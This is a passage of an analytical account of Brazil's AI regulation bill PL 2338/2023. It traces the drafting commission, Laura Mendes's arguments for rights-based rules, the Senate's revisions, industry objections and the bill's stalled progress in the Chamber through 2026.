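Groups that wanted stronger regulation welcomed the commission but criticised its membership. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital-rights organisations, asked the Senate president in an open letter to appoint more jurists, with attention to gender, regional, racial and ethnic balance. It also asked the existing members to hold diverse hearings and bring in specialists from other fields. None of the 18 jurists was Afro-Brazilian, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024), a report by IRIS, an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte. The critics also noted that the commission had no Indigenous members and that its members were concentrated in a few regions.

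Part of the explanation was a Senate rule that only people with legal training could serve. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* notes that the coalition acknowledged this rule. The rule explains the lack of engineers and social scientists but not the lack of Black or Indigenous lawyers. IRIS describes the hearings as the commission's response. Sombra had said at the first meeting that hearings would protect the members from their own biases. The panel on discrimination included prominent critics of algorithmic racism, among them Tarcízio Silva and Sílvio Almeida.

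Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) concludes that the wider range of speakers only partly solved the problem. Speakers could give evidence, but the members decided how to use it. Facial recognition is the clearest example. More than 90% of people arrested in Brazil with its help were Black, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. Several speakers wanted to ban its use in public security, but the commission did not. A more diverse membership might have decided differently, though the members also had reason to fear that Congress would reject a ban.

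When Mendes presented the draft on 1 December, she said the commission's members had paid close attention to Brazil's inequality and structural racism. The draft's rules on direct and indirect discrimination reflect this and are much firmer than those in PL 21/2020.

Juliano Maranhão, a commission member, acknowledged another limit at the same meeting, after the vote. The commission had concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people AI affects. It had left out AI's effects on employment and the environment, as well as public and private investment in the technology. He expected public policy, the national AI strategy and perhaps later laws to deal with these subjects.

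The choice kept the draft to a manageable length and suited its method, which depends on an identifiable person with a claim against an identifiable company. A job candidate rejected by a hiring program has such a claim, but the draft offers nothing comparable to an employee who loses their job because the employer bought an AI system, or to a town whose water supply is strained by a data centre. The draft lists sustainable development and well-being among its principles, but Mendes had told the commission in May that principles often give companies too little guidance.

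## Arguing for the bill, 2023 to 2026

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. In August the Senate sent it to a temporary committee, along with PL 21/2020 and other AI bills, and Eduardo Gomes became the rapporteur. Mendes argued for the text from outside the committee. She was one of five speakers at its 17 October hearing on the commission's report, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). She also defended the bill in articles written with other scholars.

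### Rights alongside risk rules

In December 2023, about two weeks after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) presented the Brazilian bill to readers abroad. Mendes wrote it with Beatriz Kira, who teaches law at the University of Sussex. They began with inequality, arguing that companies and public bodies in Brazil already used AI widely and that the harm fell mostly on people who were badly off to begin with. Their main example was policing. They wrote that predictive algorithms and facial recognition had contributed to numerous wrongful arrests, and that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black.

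They cite no source for that figure and do not give the number of arrests behind it. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that the software misidentifies Black people more often. Police decide where to put the cameras and whom to list as wanted, so a system that never made a mistake could produce a similar share. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many of the matches were wrong for each race. The difference matters for the law because stricter testing would help with faulty software but not with biased policing.

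A law based only on risk gives duties to companies and leaves a regulator to enforce them. Someone harmed by a system can complain, but must then wait for the regulator to act. Mendes and Kira wanted affected people to have claims of their own that they could take to an authority or a court. They described the rights to contest a decision and to have a human intervene as "informational due process", borrowing the old legal idea that people should get a hearing before they lose something important.

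Suppose a computer program rejects a family's application for social assistance. The family first has to know that a program was involved. They need an explanation to learn that it counted, say, the wages of a son who moved out last year. Then they can contest the refusal, and a person with the power to change the result has to review the case. If any of these steps is missing, the others help much less.

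These rights have limits. A man the police arrest because of a false match can contest it only once he is in custody. The family has to find the time and confidence to object, and Mendes had spent years describing a similar weakness in consent. The bill's duties on companies and public bodies are meant to cover cases where nobody complains or the complaint comes too late.

Mendes and Kira acknowledged that the bill mirrored the EU AI Act in many respects. Both texts define AI similarly, ban some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and list similar high-risk uses. They thought the bill stood out for its individual rights and its rules on the liability of both suppliers and operators. The contrast with Europe is narrower than this suggests, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and obtain human intervention.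 Brazilians had more to gain from such rights, since the LGPD does not guarantee human review.

### The Pontes text and generative AI

Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-president of the Senate committee, proposed replacing the bill's whole text. Mendes and Kira date his version to December 2023, though the committee received it on 28 November. They called his version a setback because it removed the chapters on affected people's rights and on governance, as well as algorithmic impact assessments, which they considered the basis of any risk-based law.

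*AMENDMENT* (2023), a summary by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, confirms that Pontes removed the rights. It also lists duties that Mendes and Kira do not mention. Companies would have had to notify the authority when they began developing a system, share assessment reports with it and put watermarks on AI-generated content. Pontes also planned a national AI council and a new way of grading risk by probability and impact. So his version was hardly deregulation, and it kept some form of assessment, although a report to the authority may be less than the public document the commission had in mind. The criticism about rights is stronger, because even if a regulator had known more about a system, the family refused assistance would have had no right under the bill to an explanation.

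The committee did not adopt his text as a whole. Its final opinion lists his amendment among those it accepted in part.

Mendes and Kira also pointed out gaps in the commission's work. They hoped Gomes would add rules for generative AI, classify risks in more detail and specify how people could exercise their rights. For generative AI, they wanted transparency towards both the people whose data are used and the organisations that deploy the systems, as well as data management that reduces discrimination during training.

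They were also concerned about social media. The EU had decided not to list the platforms' recommendation systems as high-risk, on the grounds that its Digital Services Act already dealt with their dangers. Brazil had no such law, and its platform bill, PL 2630/2020, had stalled, with municipal elections due in 2024. Omitting recommendation systems from the AI bill would therefore leave a larger gap in regulation in Brazil than in Europe.

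### What the Senate changed

Gomes presented several versions of the bill during 2024. The committee planned to vote in July but did not do so until 5 December. The full Senate passed the bill five days later without a roll-call vote, and four senators had their opposition recorded. By then, senators had proposed more than 200 amendments.

One change concerned how rights relate to risk. At a hearing in October 2023, Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023), she supported regulation by risk but objected that people affected by any system, however harmless, had the same rights. She overstated this a little, since the commission had let people contest only decisions with legal or significant effects, but the right to an explanation applied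 at every level of risk.

The Senate text moved closer to her position. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that it sorts systems by their impact on human life and fundamental rights, with different rules for each level. According to a later account by Mendes and two colleagues, both rights and duties become stronger as the risk of a particular use rises. This spares companies from explaining trivial results, but it also makes the classification more important, because someone harmed by a system not classified as high-risk may have weaker legal protection.

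Supervision changed more visibly. The commission had let the executive choose the supervisory authority. The Senate text creates a national AI governance system, the SIA, in which existing sector regulators work under the coordination of the data protection authority (ANPD). A panel of scientists and a committee of industry, university and civil society members would also take part. This arrangement settles the main disagreement about enforcement that Mendes had reported in May 2022, giving each side part of what it wanted.

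The Senate filled some of the gaps on generative AI. At a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies, a representative of the national journalists' federation said he wanted deputies to keep the clauses that allow developers to use only lawfully collected data and require them to publish a summary of their training data, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial destinada a proferir parecer ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338* (2025). João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told the same hearing that the Senate had chosen not to deal with disinformation. He supported that choice, but thought the clauses on deepfakes were too weak to stop fraud and sexual abuse. Mendes and Kira had asked for a discussion of both disinformation and synthetic media.

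Some supporters of stronger rules thought the Senate had conceded too much. In November 2024 Brasil de Fato published a commentary accusing the federal government of helping to dismantle a more protective proposal while President Lula was calling for AI governance at the G20. Brasil de Fato also reported that Gomes described the version he presented on 28 November as a balance between fundamental rights and the conditions for technological development.

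### Neither Brussels nor Texas

By the time the bill reached the Chamber, Mendes was defending the Senate's version as well as the commission's. In July 2025, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) argued in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas on AI regulation (*Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*). Virgilio Almeida is a former secretary for information technology policy at Brazil's science ministry.

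They illustrated the bill's approach with two systems. One controls irrigation and fertiliser on a farm, and needs neither explainability nor an algorithmic impact assessment. The other decides who gets access to social assistance, and has to meet stricter requirements. The examples are well chosen but easy, since the irrigation program makes no decisions about people and almost nobody would want its outputs explained. Programs that set work shifts or insurance prices would be a harder test of the bill's categories.

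The authors used "Texas" to criticise a law in the Brazilian state of Goiás, which some people were promoting as an alternative to the federal bill. They objected that it put the rights of AI developers and operators ahead of those of the people affected. Two chapters on attracting data centres suggested simpler environmental rules but did not clearly reserve any computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. A unit under the state government's secretariat would enforce the law, which they thought exposed enforcement to political interference. They warned that if Brazil adopted this approach nationally, it would export data and natural resources and import systems that did not suit it, which they compared to the extractive economies of earlier periods.

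They also wanted the Chamber to improve the Senate text in five ways:

- shared "data spaces" that would let organisations exchange data for training AI
- a stronger role in the SIA for Cade, the competition authority, against monopolistic practices
- funds for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted data
- support for research on open systems and for public-interest projects
- compulsory periodic review of Brazil's national AI plan

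None of these would add to the rights of individuals affected by a decision, whom Mendes and Kira had mainly written about in 2023. The 2025 article still defends those rights but gives much more space to industrial policy and national sovereignty, which the commission had largely left to others. The change fits the audience, since the article is meant to persuade deputies and readers who worry that regulation will leave Brazil behind.

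### Before or after the fact

The 2025 article contrasts Europe's "ex ante" model with a Brazilian one that regulates particular uses of AI "ex post". This is hard to accept if the terms have their ordinary legal meaning, in which ex ante rules apply before a company puts a product into use and ex post rules apply once something has happened. A ban applies from the start, and developers have to comply with rules on lawful training data while building a system. The article's own example of a social-assistance program needs an impact assessment, which would be of little use if officials did it only after refusing thousands of families.

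The 2022 draft also required companies to classify their systems before marketing them. Senators later argued over this step. In an amendment published by the Senado Federal, Mecias de Jesus proposed making the preliminary assessment before market entry voluntary. Although he was trying to lighten the bill, another of his amendments would still have required suppliers or developers to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment found a high risk, a duty that a purely ex post law would not impose.

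The Portuguese wording allows a more generous reading. The authors write that the bill regulates in a "deferred" way, and they praise its use of existing agencies. They may mean that Congress sets the framework now and sector regulators write the detailed rules later, as they see how companies use AI in banking or medicine. That differs from a European statute of more than 200 pages, but the difference is in when officials write the rules. Companies would still have duties before they deploy a high-risk system.

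### The case against the bill

In November 2023, the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, a group of business associations and think tanks, made a detailed case for delay in an open letter, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (2023). The coalition's members included the software association ABES and the São Paulo commerce federation, and the internet pioneer Demi Getschko also signed. The signatories asked the Senate to extend the committee's term, carry out a regulatory impact analysis and build on PL 21/2020.

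On cost, they argued that the bill's liability rules and penalties would put Brazil among the world's strictest regulators. Research and investment would go elsewhere, and Brazil would consume AI instead of producing it. They cited an estimate that generative AI could raise Brazilian productivity by about 1.5 percentage points over ten years, but the letter did not estimate how much of that gain would be lost because of the bill. They also noted that none of the seven leading countries in AI belonged to the EU, but the AI Act cannot have caused that, because the EU had not yet adopted it. Their request for an impact analysis was still reasonable, because a small company may have to pay for documentation and testing before it has any customers.

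Mendes and her co-authors answered in 2025 that the bill's purpose was to promote responsible innovation by giving companies legal certainty, and that using existing regulators would lower costs over time. They pointed to Pix, Brazil's popular instant-payment system, which grew out of cooperation between the central bank and financial institutions in a heavily regulated sector. Pix shows that strict regulation and rapid innovation can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about a start-up's compliance costs, since the central bank helped create it. Mendes and her co-authors too gave no estimate of the bill's cost.

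Critics also feared that the law would be out of date or unclear. The coalition observed that the commission had delivered its report only a month after Brazilians first got access to a generative AI platform, and that international standards were still changing. At the October 2023 hearing the lawyer Patricia Peck agreed that Brazil needed an AI law but wanted it limited to the essentials. She thought risks were harder to assess under general wording than under rules written for, say, health care or smart cars. She also said that a sensible rule can cause problems. Minimising the use of personal data, for example, usually protects people, but a service trying to tell a human from a deepfake may need more data, perhaps even the person's heartbeat.

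Mendes had partly conceded the point about timing when she and Kira asked for rules on generative AI. The later answer was to make the law flexible, with sandboxes for testing new systems, rules written jointly by industry and public authorities, and sector agencies that can adapt. This makes the law less likely to become obsolete, but it works against the promise of certainty. A company that wants to know what counts as an adequate impact assessment may have to wait for its regulator to decide.

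The coalition also complained that the bill drew heavily on the EU proposal. It preferred separate rules for each sector and asked why the civil aviation agency, which had issued 4,098 rules since 2006, should not supervise AI in aviation. In 2025 Mendes and her colleagues replied that the Senate text was "in no way" a copy. They said senators had considered four substitute texts and had chosen less prescriptive rules and more decentralised supervision than Europe. They agreed with critics that the European law was at high risk of becoming obsolete, and cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on the loss of competitiveness.

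The reply is convincing on supervision, because under the SIA sector agencies such as the aviation regulator have a central role, which is much of what the coalition had asked for. It is less convincing on the basic structure. The risk categories, the closer scrutiny of high-risk uses and the impact assessments still resemble the European approach, as Mendes herself had written in 2023. Critics still have to show which borrowed rule suits Brazil badly, however, since resemblance is not a defect in itself.

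### Where she sees the danger

In these two articles, the dangers come mainly from AI systems already in use. The 2023 article stresses discrimination, wrongful arrests and disinformation. Both warn that AI can deepen Brazil's inequalities, and the 2025 article also warns of technological dependence.

The 2025 article mentions "existential risks" in its opening lines, where it recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives warned the US Congress in 2023 about such risks to humanity. They asked for extensive, preventive regulation, including an agency to license models. Two years later their position was very different, a change the article attributes partly to the industry's alignment with the Trump administration. The article cites the episode to show how far the companies had shifted. Mendes and Kira likewise mentioned the 2023 dispute over safety at OpenAI only to argue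 that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Neither article takes a position on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee chaired by Luisa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, held twelve meetings on it between May and September. In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) found that about 33% of the outside speakers came from companies, 28% from government, 22% from civil society and 15% from the scientific and technical community. Data Privacy Brasil, which Bioni co-directs, published the study.

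Speakers at the hearings reopened questions the Senate had apparently settled. They disagreed about whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and the telecoms agency Anatel. They also disagreed about the definition of AI, the levels of risk, and whether the law should regulate general-purpose models or only the systems built on them. The last question matters for the approach Mendes defends, judging AI by how people use it, because a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses that its developer cannot foresee.

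On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said deputies were still drafting their text and progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). An agreement would save time, because any changes the Chamber makes have to go back to the Senate. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI for the campaign.

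Part of informational due process was advancing in a separate bill, on the rights of consumers who use AI, which the Chamber's science and technology committee approved in June. The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

The Chamber was still discussing PL 2338/2023 on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 3 December, the Chamber passed a different technology bill. It aims to increase competition in digital markets and stop large platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, 2026). That bill now goes to the Senate.
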